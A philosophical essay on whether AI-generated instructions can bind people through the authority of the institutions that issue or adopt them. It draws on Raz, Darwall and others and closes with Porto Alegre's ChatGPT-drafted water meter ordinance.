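# Whether AI outputs can carry the authority of the institutions that answer for them

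## What it means for an instruction to bind

Practical authority is the standing to give someone a duty to do something by telling them to do it. Courts, police officers, parliaments and employers are the usual examples, and philosophers have long argued about its source and limits. Public bodies and companies now use AI systems to produce instructions that their staff used to write, such as tax demands, notices cancelling a grant, or the order in which a driver must make deliveries. It is not obvious that an AI system could have authority over anyone. One reply is that it doesn't need to, because an institution that does have authority stands behind the instruction and has to answer for it, much as a police force answers for an order given by one of its officers. Whether this reply works depends on what makes an instruction binding.

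### Advice, orders and threats

When a doctor examines a driver's eyes and finds that his night vision has got worse, he has good reason to believe it. If she adds that he ought not to drive after dark, he would be unwise to ignore her, but ordinarily he has no duty to obey her or to explain himself if he doesn't. A judge who bans him from driving after dark gives him a duty he did not have before, and he has it even if he thinks the judge is wrong about his eyes.

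The doctor has theoretical authority, meaning that her expertise gives others reason to believe something but no duty to obey. The judge has practical authority, and the ban is a directive, an instruction that purports to bind the person it addresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes the distinction as one between reasons for belief and reasons for action. Heidi Hurd rejects it. She thinks the idea of practical authority is incoherent and treats political authorities as experts on duties that people already have. If she were right, the question about AI would be nearly settled, since a system that identified people's duties more accurately than a court would have at least as much authority as the court. Most philosophers of authority resist that conclusion. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, takes up David Estlund's question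 to the expert who wants to rule: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Peter thinks being correct can be part of the answer, and it may well be, but it is hard to see how it could be the whole answer.

When a state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, to use the encyclopedia's example, drivers acquire a duty to obey it and a further duty not to interfere with its enforcement. The duty comes from the source of the limit, not the merits of the number, so if the state had picked 50, drivers would have had a duty to keep to 50. Philosophers call this kind of reason content-independent. This poses a particular problem for AI outputs, because a capable system can supply good content most readily, but good content doesn't turn a recommendation into a directive.

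The power to make people obey is not authority either. A robber who drops a tree across the road can slow every car to walking pace, but this gives drivers no duty to slow down for him. In Estlund's example, a dictator's child gives an order, and the father's government will respond with violence if people ignore it. Everyone who hears the order has an excellent reason to obey it, but the child still seems to have no authority over them. Force can even be justified without amounting to authority. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, cite an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz: someone who knocks out people who have a dangerous disease and locks them up may be right to do so, but does not exercise authority over them. A program that can stop a benefit payment or lock a worker out of an account has this kind of power, whether or not it also has authority.

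Philosophers use "de facto authority" for a body that claims a right to rule and generally gets its way because people accept the claim, and "legitimate authority" for one that really has the right. Raz thinks a political authority can seldom be legitimate without also being effective, since much of its use is in getting many people to coordinate. Effectiveness also depends on legitimacy, according to *Public Constitutional AI*, a 2024 essay on the legitimacy of AI systems. The essay describes compliance without recognised authority as fragile, because it rests on constant surveillance and the threat of force.

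On a thinner notion of political authority, held by Robert Ladenson among others, the state has authority if it is justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. Someone who held that view could accept an AI-written tax demand as long as the tax office was justified in collecting the money. Institutions that send such letters usually claim something harder to establish, which is that the recipient has a duty to pay because the office has demanded it.

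### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz presents the problem as how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His solution, the service conception, is that an authority has to do something for the people under it. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens reduces this to the thought that you are more likely to do what you already ought to do if you let someone else decide for you.

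Raz's account centres on the normal justification thesis, which holds that one person normally has authority over another when the other would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A driver on an unfamiliar road, for example, has reasons to get home and not to kill anyone. If she works out a safe speed herself at every bend, she will sometimes get it wrong because she is tired or late or overestimates her driving, and the drivers around her will be making different guesses. Over many journeys, she does better by treating the limit of 55 as settled. On Raz's view, that is enough for the limit to give her a real duty, not merely a reason to behave as though she had one. Stephen Darwall (2011) rejects this step in *Authority, Accountability,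 and Preemption*, arguing that such benefits are "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority.

The thesis justifies authority only over people who would do better by obeying, and only on the matters where they would. Raz therefore doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. On Peter's reading, a directive that helps people only by luck also lacks legitimate authority. She imagines a flight attendant who panics during an evacuation and yells random instructions that happen to empty the plane. The passengers were right to be glad of him, but Peter thinks he had only de facto authority, because legitimate authority requires some ability to identify the passengers' reasons, or a readiness to defer to someone who has it.

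Raz adds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to their subjects, a requirement he calls the dependence thesis. A highway department meets it by setting a speed limit of 55 because of the sight lines and the crash record, but not by setting a limit of 15 on the same stretch to bring in fines. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, states a stronger requirement, that a command must result from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the subjects' reasons. The difference hardly matters for a human official, but it matters a good deal for software. If a directive need only rest on the right reasons, a program whose outputs track those reasons might be enough. If the authority must itself have tried to weigh them, an office that sends out a figure nobody there has considered has not met the requirement, even if the figure is good.

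The independence condition excludes instructions about decisions that a person should make for herself, even if she would make them badly. The encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would find alone. It may still be better for Alf to choose his own friends. A speed limit easily meets the condition because choosing one's own speed on a highway does very little to make a life one's own, but directions about whom to visit would not meet it.

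The pre-emption thesis describes how a directive affects the driver's reasoning when it meets these conditions. It gives the driver a pre-emptive reason, which replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh rather than being added to them. The driver does not weigh the speed limit against the dry road and the light traffic, because the people who set the limit were supposed to have weighed such things already, and the limit replaces them. A directive need not replace every reason. A manager's instruction can displace an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but the manager may not have the authority to settle whether the task is too dangerous or immoral to do.

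Critics object that letting a rule exclude other considerations is either irrational or empty. Following a rule is sometimes plainly a mistake, and a person can only find out when by thinking about the considerations the rule was meant to exclude. Raz's main reply is that people should look out for clear exceptions and not reconsider the other cases. That seems right for speed limits, where a driver can see a clear exception, such as a bleeding passenger. It helps less when someone receives a tax demand that doesn't show how the total was calculated, because they may have no way of telling a clear error from a correct but unwelcome total.

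In the 2006 article, Raz wrote that authorities must be knowable to exist, meaning that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority and what its directives are. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work imply the opposite, and argues that Raz has to choose between them. If knowability is a condition, an output from a system whose reliability no outsider can judge would not bind on its own merits. Perhaps it could still bind if people had good grounds for trusting the office that used the system, but that would be a different kind of authority from the system's own.

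### Authority from somewhere else

Many ordinary directives have only derivative authority, meaning that they bind because of another authority behind them. This is common in legislation. Parliament often delegates some of its lawmaking power to another body, such as a local council, the example Edwards gives in *Delegated legislation*. According to InforMEA's *secondary legislation*, a glossary entry from the United Nations portal on environmental treaties, rules made in this way have the same legal force as the parent Act but cannot exceed its scope. *Delegation* (2005), a chapter in a treatise of legal philosophy, calls the lower body's dependence on the legislature "subordination by derivation".

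Suppose a statute lets a council set speed limits between 20 and 55 miles an hour on its own roads, and the council passes a by-law setting a limit of 30 outside a school. A driver who has never heard of the council has a legal duty to obey that limit, just as if the legislature had written it into the statute. If the council instead posts a limit of 15, or puts up its sign on a road belonging to the next county, it has acted ultra vires (beyond its legal powers) and the sign has no legal force. This is true even if 15 might have been the wiser speed.

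People can carry derivative authority as well as texts. A sheriff's deputy at the scene of a crash waves the traffic down to 10. As a private citizen she could only have asked. If she orders a motorist to wash her car, nothing follows, because the sheriff could not have ordered it either. And if the sheriff has put her in charge of one road, her signals have no force on another, even though the sheriff's would. Derivative authority can be narrower than its source but never wider. (Whether the deputy uses a power that has passed to her, or the law simply treats her act as the sheriff's, is the difference between delegation and attribution.)

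A by-law can be legally valid without creating a duty in Raz's sense. A court will check whether the council stayed within its legal powers, while Raz's test is whether drivers do better by their own reasons when they follow the council's limits. The statute behind the by-law might also be one that nobody has a moral duty to obey, in which case the by-law would inherit no moral authority from it. So a legal ruling that a computer-made decision was valid would be important evidence about whether it bound anyone, but it could not settle the moral question by itself.

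### Who answers to whom

Writers on AI often say that an output has authority if there is accountability for it. The word covers two duties, one owed by the person subject to a directive and the other by the institution that issued it. Suppose a council sets a speed limit of 30 outside a school and a driver passes at 50. A police officer may stop her, and a court may require her to explain herself and pay a fine. Her duty to account for obeying or disobeying is the answerability of the subject. On Darwall's view, as Star and Delmas set it out, having this sort of claim on people is part of having authority over them. The council may also have to show that it had the power to set the limit, explain why it chose 30, take down a misplaced sign and repay the fines. This duty to explain a directive, correct it and bear the consequences is the accountability of the institution.

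An institution can call people to account without being accountable itself, and the reverse is also possible. An occupying army may question civilians every day at its checkpoints and never explain itself to any of them. The maker of a ladder that collapses has to explain, recall the product and pay, but no one has ever had a duty to obey a ladder company. In the same way, an institution's accountability for an AI output does not make that output binding.

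There are still good reasons to think that institutional accountability plays some part in whether an instruction binds. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that the people exercising power within an institution should be those with the authority to do so there, and nobody can check this if the institution need not disclose who decided. His earlier *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes a justification of the outcome from an explanation of how the decision was made, including the procedures people followed and the evidence they used. A council could justify the limit of 30 outside the school after the fact by pointing to the crash figures, but that would not show that someone entitled to set the limit had set it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a similar case from welfare administration, in which a system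 classifies benefit claims correctly but the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule, a complaint that more accurate software would not remove.

Nathan Adams goes further and makes responsibility a condition of having the standing to command. The encyclopedia discusses his proposal alongside a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. George, who opposes the Nazis, accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else they could find. By following their orders he slows production, and so acts better on his own reasons. Raz's test therefore appears to give the Nazis authority over George, which can't be right. Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. These conditions exclude the Nazis. They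 also seem easier for a tax office to meet than for the software it runs, which gives some support to the idea that the office could supply what the software lacks.

Suppose the council replaces the painted sign outside the school with an electronic one, on which a program changes the limit through the day according to the traffic. Neither sign has authority of its own, but the painted one displayed a number the council had chosen, so a driver who obeyed it was obeying the council. Nobody at the council chose the 25 that the electronic sign shows this afternoon. The councillors did choose the program, may have fixed the range it works within, and will have to answer for it if a child is hurt. That might be enough to make 25 the council's directive, or it might only put the council in the position of the ladder company. The same question arises for an AI system with no authority of its own.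 Can its output still bind because an accountable institution issued or adopted it?

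## Darwall's alarm clock: can a machine's command bind anyone?

The institution behind an AI system matters much less if a machine can bind people on its own. Some philosophers think a machine could, even one as simple as a bedside clock with a recorded voice. Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, used the clock example in 2011 to argue that it can't, in a dispute with Raz over where the duty to obey comes from.

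### Two ways to move someone off your foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving a man a reason to get off your foot. You might wince, so that he sees you are in pain, regards the pain as bad and steps back. You needn't address him for this to work, and anyone able to end the pain would have the same reason, though he is best placed to act on it. Alternatively, you might tell him to get off, which claims a right to demand that he move. He can treat your demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have that right and that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that exists only because someone has the standing to demand an act and to hold the other person accountable for it.

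The article also imagines a man who lets a rule against stepping on people's feet override everything else he might want to do, yet denies that he owes obedience to anyone, including God. Nobody could fault his behaviour, but Darwall holds that he recognises no one's right not to be stepped on. He also can't consistently think of himself as morally obligated, because an obligation is something that others may hold him to. Logic also imposes requirements that nobody ordinarily has the standing to demand we meet. A calculator can show a taxpayer that his columns don't add up, and reason requires him to accept this, but he doesn't owe it to the calculator to do so.

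Darwall builds his theory from four notions and defines each in terms of the others. Someone has practical authority over you if and only if you have a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and are responsible to her for complying. You are responsible to her if and only if she has the authority to make some valid demand of you. A demand is valid when it is within the authority of someone who has practical authority over you. A second-personal reason is a reason that comes from a valid demand.

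Darwall deliberately defines the four notions in terms of one another. He argues that no premise that leaves out all four can entail a conclusion that contains any of them. Even if the clock always picked the right moment, everyone would be better off obeying it and nobody dared ignore it, it would not follow that anyone had a duty to obey. On this view, good consequences can still count, but only if the premises already include somebody's standing to make demands.

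A circle of definitions proves little to someone who defines authority differently, as Raz does. His service conception would establish authority without relying on the circle, because the reasons an authority helps people comply with need not include anyone's standing to demand anything. If Raz is right, Darwall's claim is false, so Darwall looks for cases that pass Raz's test but produce no authority.

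### A voice at the bedside

In Darwall's best-known case, which Star and Delmas discuss, an alarm clock plays a recorded voice: "You must get out of bed now!" Someone who regularly oversleeps and regrets it might do well to treat the voice as a binding order. But Darwall thinks that if he stays in bed, he has not disobeyed anyone. Nobody can blame him for defying the clock, and his reasons for staying in bed count for as much as they did before the voice started.

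To test whether the clock lacks authority because it is a machine, Darwall replaces it with a person hired to come to the bedside and provide what he calls an "authority experience". He thinks the hired man, though he can shout, frown and sound disappointed, has no more standing to order the sleeper about than the recording had. If Darwall is right, making an AI system more fluent or more like a person does not give it authority, since a person in the same position has none either.

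Darwall's financial expert is a better test of Raz's view, because she does know more than he does. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes the case in full. Darwall supposes that he has prudential reasons to save for retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others, and that he would comply with them best by deferring to the expert. He grants that making his own choices has some value but supposes that it doesn't outweigh the benefit. He also stipulates that he does better only if he treats her as entitled to order him to invest, not just to advise it. Raz's test seems to give her authority over him. Yet if he ignores her and buys a boat, he has been foolish with his own money but has not failed in any duty to her.

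Raz claimed only that passing his test is the normal way to establish authority, not that it always suffices. McBride finds that Raz's reply doesn't rely on this qualification, so the pension expert's case can't be dismissed as an exception. The case also fits poorly with Raz's own view that anyone exercising authority appeals to a duty to obey, since it is hard to see how the expert's skill with pensions could create such a duty.

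Darwall's diagnosis, that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind, comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which criticised philosophers who justified blame and punishment by their good effects. Blaming a clerk might calm an angry office, but the clerk is to blame only if they did something wrong. Darwall applies the same thought to rights, arguing that even if protecting a supposed right would do the most good, as John Stuart Mill might claim, this would not show that anyone has it. Interviewed by Marshall in *From the Second Person*, he applies it to authority too, saying that Raz fails to separate whether it would be desirable to treat someone as having authority from whether that person has it.

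Raz would deny that he has confused two questions, since on his account there is no further fact beyond what the test covers. Star and Delmas similarly complain that only someone already inside Darwall's circle of concepts, or close to it, will find the diagnosis compelling. They give more weight to the cases, because a reader can react to the clock or the expert before choosing a theory.

### Raz's replies

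In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) answered Darwall at length, partly by arguing that they had different projects. Raz was explaining the authority that governments claim over their subjects and parents over their children, not rights and duties in general. He took Darwall's second-personal account to be about who may demand that people perform duties they already have, or compensate for breaking them, whereas his own was about the power to impose new duties. The distinction is real, since a man who gets a letter reminding him to repay a loan already had that duty, while a man summoned to an interview gains a new one. But Star and Delmas doubt that it settles the dispute, because both philosophers say they are explaining the ordinary concept of authority. Darwall confirmed to them by email that this was his aim.

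Raz also argued that the financial expert fails his test after all. At first, only she knows which fund suits Darwall. When she names it, he believes her because she is an expert. He then knows as well as she does which fund to choose and gains nothing further by treating her words as an order, so her authority is only theoretical.

McBride finds two principles in this reply. One is that an instruction fails the normal justification thesis if, once the expert has given it, both sides know equally well what ought to be done. The other is that the person receiving the instruction must be able to know that the expert knows better, since otherwise her answer would not give him knowledge of what to do. She then loses her advantage on each new question he brings her as soon as she answers it, so she never acquires authority over his investments in general.

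Raz makes an exception for instructions that coordinate people or draw a line where there was none. McBride does not explain why the argument does not apply to a rule about which side of the road to drive on. The most likely explanation is that there was nothing for an expert to know until the legislature created the answer by choosing a side.

An AI program that predicts which pension fund will do best is in the expert's position, because anyone with good grounds for trusting it can just believe the prediction. A program that assigns landing slots to aircraft or delivery rounds to drivers settles a question that often had no single correct answer beforehand. If Raz's account gives any machine authority of its own, it will be over assignments like these rather than predictions. Even then, an assignment only helps if the other pilots or drivers follow theirs too, and they usually do because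 an airport or an employer has told them to.

The alarm clock is harder for Raz to answer in this way, because the sleeper already knows he should get up and would still do better by taking the voice as an order. Raz could say that people should decide for themselves when to sleep and wake. Raz made a similar reply about a man who ignores his cookery teacher, arguing that people's reluctance to give the teacher authority reflects the value of choosing for oneself. Darwall answers that the teacher gains no authority even if all the man wants is to cook as well as possible.

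There may be a simpler reply. Raz writes, in a line Owens quotes, that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". A sleeper who sets his own alarm moves the decision only from himself at midnight to himself at seven, so there is no other person whose authority the clock could carry.

Star and Delmas think Raz has to avoid two mistakes in spelling out the requirement that subjects be able to know who has authority. A requirement that is too weak will admit people who plainly have no authority, while one that is too strong will have subjects know so much that they are merely believing an expert. The second mistake is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ground an AI system's authority in its track record, because the better people can verify the record, the more their compliance looks like justified belief.

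### Giving the clock authority

Star and Delmas defend Raz and go further than he does. Suppose a man hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and the coach orders him to get up at seven. In their view, the order binds him. If he stays in bed, people can criticise him for imprudence, even if it would be odd to say that he had wronged the coach. They think Darwall assumes, without enough argument, that all practical authority must be the kind that supports moral blame.

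They also try to explain why so many people side with Darwall about such cases. We are seldom sure what is best for another adult, so we hesitate to let anyone give orders about it. But if a teacher knew exactly what was best for her student, and he had good reason to believe that she knew, they think it would no longer be strange to say that she had authority over him. Sometimes it would be best for the student to choose for himself, and she could direct him to do that.

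An obvious objection is that the coach's authority, if he has any, comes from the contract. Darwall could accept that kind of authority. In the interview with Marshall, he says that by agreeing to be interviewed he gave his interviewer the standing to send him questions. Star and Delmas respond with the example of a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and gives you a life-changing instruction. Darwall can say the stranger lacks authority because you never agreed to give him any, but Raz can say it is because you have no good grounds for trusting him, so the example doesn't settle which of them is right. It suggests, though, that accuracy alone isn't enough on either account, which matters for a system that has built a detailed profile of someone who never asked for its help.

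These replies rest on what Star and Delmas call the minimalist conception of practical authority. They ask how anyone can be subject to a directive from outside himself, and they do not require the directive to come from another person's will. When a passer-by sees someone in pain, for example, the pain gives him a reason to help, and they count that fact as a directive. They extend this reasoning to a reliable alarm clock. If its instructions regularly lead people to do what they already had reason to do, the clock could have practical authority and its instructions could be pre-emptive reasons. They call this a radical version of Raz's thesis and leave the full argument for it to later work by Star.

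The minimalist conception may be a good account of why people should listen to reliable devices, but it is much less useful to a tax office, because a clock with practical authority only in this sense gives nobody a duty. Star and Delmas say that a stranger who shouts that the ice is cracking has this kind of authority, though they allow that the person on the ice may owe the stranger nothing. A tax office that claimed the same authority for its software would be saying that taxpayers have good reason to follow the software's directions. It could not infer that they owed it obedience, or that it could fairly penalise them for refusing.

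In *The Role of Authority*, Hershovitz argues that Raz is wrong to look for the job that authority does, because authority has no characteristic job, and even if it had one, being able to do it would not establish that anyone had authority. He starts instead from the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and says that justifying the authority of a role requires justifying the practice it belongs to. This fits the fact that a cook takes orders from the head chef and not from a better chef eating in the dining room. On this account, the hired man at the bedside lacks such a role, because there is no established practice of contractors ordering people out of bed. A dispatch program in an ambulance station at least has a place in a practice, but Hershovitz's argument alone doesn't settle whether it occupies the dispatcher's role or is equipment used by the person who does.

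### The sergeant and the private

Darwall's example of authority within a role is a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. Although the private can't give her orders in return, Darwall argues that her order presupposes something they share.

If the private refuses without an excuse, the sergeant will think him to blame. On Darwall's view, to blame someone is to address him as someone who ought to be able to see that he is at fault. So when the sergeant gives the order, she has to assume that the private can recognise her authority, comply because of it, and hold himself responsible if he doesn't. An adviser needs to assume much less. A doctor can say "trust me, take these pills" to a patient who will never understand why, and the patient still has a reason to take them. But it makes no sense to hold a man responsible for ignoring a reason he couldn't appreciate even when someone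 pointed it out.

Suppose the private hesitates and the sergeant reminds him that she can put him in detention. Someone with no authority over him could threaten him with the same detention. That threat might get him to do the push-ups just as quickly, but in Darwall's terms it would give him a reason of the wrong kind. The sergeant's reminder is legitimate only because she already has the standing to hold him to the order. According to a review of Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint*, a private who disobeys a valid order would in some sense wrong the sergeant, as well as make a mistake.

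If a loudspeaker running an AI system takes the sergeant's place, the private can still understand an order and hold himself to it. The difficulty is whether the loudspeaker can give one. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, sets out two practical capacities that Raz requires of anything claiming authority. It must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what those directives are without weighing the reasons for and against them. A language model that prints "do ten push-ups" seems to meet both requirements. The paper adds the capacity to issue directives at all, and it connects the duty that a directive creates with the will of whoever utters it. It is far from clear whose will that would be when a model has composed the order.

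*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), a paper on the norms that should govern people's dealings with AI systems, says that if authority requires moral responsibility, and AI systems lack it, then they can only act as though they had authority. In that case, the paper suggests, an AI giving orders is like a small girl bossing her older siblings about. Her siblings may play along, but her orders don't oblige them to. The paper also warns that some people may believe an AI has authority over them, or behave as if it did. The AI could then become a de facto authority without having the standing to give binding orders.

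Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, excludes the clock for a different reason. Himma treats authority as a personal relationship, which can hold only between beings that are aware of themselves and of each other and can communicate. This rules out plants and boxes, and by the same reasoning it rules out clocks. Himma also thinks an order is effective because of the threat behind it, which gives people a self-interested reason to obey. Darwall thinks reasons of that sort cannot ground authority, so the two agree about the clock without sharing a theory of obedience. But Himma's condition, taken strictly, is also a problem for institutions, because a tax office isn't aware of itself. If the office has authority, the condition has to apply to the people who act for it, and it then matters that some of them did act.

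A machine might still be able to meet Darwall's conditions. *Artificial Persons*, a 2026 paper on whether AI systems could count as persons, finds no conceptual reason why an AI could not form judgements and limit its own actions in the light of moral norms. It adds that leading language models already show considerable competence of this kind, though perhaps not enough. A system that could recognise other people's demands and answer for its conduct might have the basic standing that Darwall ascribes to every such being, and could perhaps demand that people not mistreat it. But that standing would not give it a sergeant's authority, since every private has it too and no private can order the others to do push-ups. Even an AI that was a full moral agent would need a rank or an office before it could order people to pay a tax.

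### The same recording in a barracks

Whether a machine needs an institution behind it therefore depends on which account of authority is correct. For Star and Delmas, a device needs nobody behind it if it reliably directs people towards what they ought to do. Raz leaves some room for a device that coordinates people, if they can know that it does this well. For Darwall, a machine cannot bind anyone by itself if it lacks the competence to hold people to account, and even that competence would not give it any special right to command. On his view, an AI-written tax demand binds people only if someone with the standing to make the demand is making it through the machine.

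In simple cases, a machine can carry a person's authority. Suppose a barracks buys the sleeper's alarm clock and plays its recording over the loudspeakers at six every morning, on the commanding officer's orders. The device and its words are the same as before, but the soldiers now have a duty to get up, and any who stay in bed will answer for it to the officer. The officer chose the words and the hour, whereas an AI system may choose both, so it takes a separate argument to show that authority can pass through such a system.

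### Whether the institution has to answer too

Accountability is one of the four notions in Darwall's circle, which makes his theory attractive to people who think that AI outputs can bind when an accountable institution stands behind them. But in his theory, the person subject to authority is accountable to whoever holds it. The man on your foot answers to you, and the private answers to the sergeant. Nothing in the four definitions requires the sergeant to answer to the private. So if there is no authority without accountability in this sense, a tax office's authority implies that taxpayers answer to the office, but not that the office must answer to taxpayers for its software.

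Darwall needs a separate claim to show that the institution is answerable as well as the subject, namely that genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it. He argues that holding the private responsible for obeying the order assumes that the private can hold himself responsible by accepting the sergeant's authority. It must therefore be reasonable to expect the private to accept that authority, so the authority must rest on grounds consistent with his equal standing as a person. Darwall thinks this can support a contractualist theory of morality, in which principles must be justifiable to each person, and he conjectures that it can support similar theories of political and legal authority.

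Even if that argument succeeds, an authority can be justifiable to people without being accountable to them. A football referee's authority is easy to justify to the players, who couldn't have a proper game without it. A player must leave the field when the referee shows him a red card, and the referee need not explain the decision to him or reverse it if the replay shows it was wrong. The referee may have to answer to the league because of how football is organised, but that isn't part of what makes the red card binding on the player.

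Some institutional accountability seems to follow from Darwall's premises. If the sergeant had no authority over the private, trying to direct him by threats would violate his standing as a person, and he could demand that she stop. He must therefore be entitled to object that an order was outside her powers. Similarly, a person who receives an AI-written demand could ask whether it really came from the office and what gives the office the right to make it, and the office would owe her an answer. These premises alone would not require the office to explain the amount, or to refund her if the amount was wrong.

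Those further duties need an argument about what people can reasonably accept, and that argument will vary with the case. Players can accept a referee who never reverses himself, because a wrong decision loses them only a match and play has to go on. It is much harder to see why anyone should accept a tax office that sends automated demands, makes errors the recipients can't detect, and never corrects them. A working means of correction may well be a condition of such an office's authority. But this depends on how often mistakes happen and how much harm they do, as well as on the idea of an order, so someone could accept Darwall's whole circle and still dispute the conclusion.

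The private has to be able to accept the sergeant's authority, but he needn't see why she chose ten push-ups instead of twelve. An office might similarly argue that people need only accept its right to assess them, and that the model producing the assessments can remain unexplained. Lazar's lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives reason to doubt this. He describes the most powerful AI systems as deeply inscrutable and finds it hard to see how they could satisfy even a basic requirement of publicity. Darwall tells Marshall that it is hard to hold people accountable to standards that nobody can state publicly. A demand for £312 by Friday is public in one sense, since anyone can tell whether the taxpayer has paid. But if no one can state the rule that made her liable, she can't tell whether the office stayed within the authority she was supposed to accept.

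For the gravest decisions, even a justified institution that corrects its mistakes may not be enough. Susienka, drawing on Darwall's earlier work on respect, argues that a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for life-saving treatment, is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what is at stake for her and tells her the outcome. A court could publish its rules, hear every appeal and compensate every victim of error, and still not provide such a person. The argument concerns what respect requires, and doesn't show that a prison sentence produced without such a person would lack authority. But the prisoner would have a complaint that the court could not answer by showing that its software was accurate, or by accepting responsibility afterwards.

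## Three ways to pass authority on, and a city ordinance written by ChatGPT

The commanding officer chose the words that woke the barracks. When an AI system composes the words, the institution needs another way to give them its authority. It might use the system as an instrument, appoint it as a delegate, or adopt what it produces. These arrangements differ in who authors the directive, what the system must be able to do, and who answers for the result.

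### Signals, deputies and drafts

A traffic signal is an instrument. The highway department has decided that drivers must stop at a red light, and the signal shows them when to stop. The department is the author of the directive. The signal needs no judgement, but it must be reliable and visible to drivers. If it shows green on both crossing roads and two cars collide, the department has to explain what went wrong.

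An instrument can do more than repeat a fixed message. Many traffic lights use sensors in the road to time their changes, so no official chose a red light for 8:14 this morning. Drivers still have to stop, because the department decided in advance what a red light would mean and what could cause one. A program that multiplies a taxpayer's income by a rate in a statute also just calculates what the legislature has already required. The comparison to an instrument fits less well when the institution has decided less in advance. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar says a system applying pre-programmed rules may be only a tool of the people who installed it. If it has learned its own rules, and works at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, he thinks it may be exercising power itself.

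A sheriff's deputy is a delegate. The sheriff gives her the power to direct traffic at a crash, and she decides which lane to close, so she is the author of the order. To use the power properly, she has to understand its purpose and limits, and notice when an ambulance needs to be treated differently from other traffic. She answers for how she uses it, and the sheriff answers for choosing and supervising her. An AI system may well have the practical skills, but it is harder to see how it could account for closing the wrong lane, or hold drivers to its orders in the way Darwall requires. The sheriff could switch it off to prevent further mistakes, but that would not make it answer for the one it made. The law also often restricts passing on delegated powers, even from one person to another.

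Adoption starts with an existing text, whatever its source. A minister who signs a letter drafted by an assistant has sent that letter herself. If a trade association writes a bill and a parliament enacts it, parliament has made the law. The drafter needs no authority or understanding of the subject, as long as the text is clear enough for people to follow. For purposes of authority, the institution is the author because its act turned the draft into a directive, and it answers for the whole text. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, made this explicit in a 2023 bill to regulate AI models, which he wrote with ChatGPT's help. *The Death of the Legal Author* reports that one section of the bill attributed any errors to its human authors, not to the language model.

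Adoption is the most promising of the three models for current AI systems because it requires so little of the device. It requires more of the institution, where someone must have the power to adopt the text and must do something that counts as adopting it.

### The argument for derived authority

The argument that an AI output can bind people through an institution has four premises:

1. The institution has authority over these people in this matter.
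2. It may issue directives by this means.
3. It has made this output its own.
4. The people addressed answer to the institution for complying, and the institution answers to them for the output.

If all four are true, the output binds those people as the institution's directive.

Premise 1 matters most morally and has nothing to do with AI. If a tax office has no right to tax foreign visitors, buying software does not give it one. Premise 2 is about the means. If a council can set speed limits only through a by-law passed at a public meeting, a limit that the mayor announces on the radio has no force, even if every councillor agrees with it.

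The three models apply to premise 3. A signal's output belongs to the department because the department has already settled what it means. If a deputy's order counts as the sheriff's, that is because the sheriff gave her the power. A draft becomes the parliament's when parliament enacts it.

Premise 4 says that both the subjects and the institution have a duty to answer. Darwall's account of authority covers the subjects' duty, but the institution's duty needs a separate defence, as the football referee shows. Someone who finds that defence unconvincing can drop the institution's duty from the premise. They would then have to accept more AI outputs as binding, because the argument would also cover institutions that never explain or correct anything.

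A common complaint about AI-written directives is that nobody wrote them. This challenges premise 3, since it is hard to see how an office could own a demand that no one there composed. The complaint has some force against the instrument model, because the department is the author of a red light only because it decided what red lights are for. It has very little force against adoption, because ministers and parliaments have always issued texts that other people composed, and made them their own by signing them or voting for them.

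### Porto Alegre's water meters

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the municipal water department from charging property owners to replace stolen water meters. The city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has published his 49-word prompt and ChatGPT's answer online, next to its own staff's revision. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, returned eight articles and a justification, and the text went into the council's electronic system unaltered on 7 June. The justification stopped partway through because the chatbot had reached its length limit. When the council's drafting staff replied that the text was incomplete, Rosário's office sent a new justification, also written by ChatGPT.

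The prompt asked only for a ban on the charge. ChatGPT added that owners must report a theft immediately and that the department must replace the meter within 30 days. Under its draft, an owner would not pay for water for the period without a meter if the department missed that deadline. The department could still charge for the new meter if the owner's negligence had led to the theft. The final law kept all of these additions, with some rewording.

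In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, Rosário said he had presented the text to his colleagues without making a single change. He hadn't changed it, but the council's staff turned the bill into a new article of the city's 1987 law on water and sewerage and cut a provision that would have let the department issue supplementary rules. They also replaced "owner" with "user of the service", so where a tenant holds the water account, the tenant rather than the owner is exempt from the charge and has to report the theft.

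The bill then went through the usual checks. In July the council's legal office found it lawful in an advisory opinion, *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023). The office noted that users are normally responsible for looking after their meters, but found nothing to prevent a law from shifting the cost to the city. The bill would need an absolute majority. In August the constitution and justice committee cleared it by seven votes to none, according to the certificate attached to its report, *Parecer CCJ* (2023). Rosário, the committee's vice-president, voted for it.

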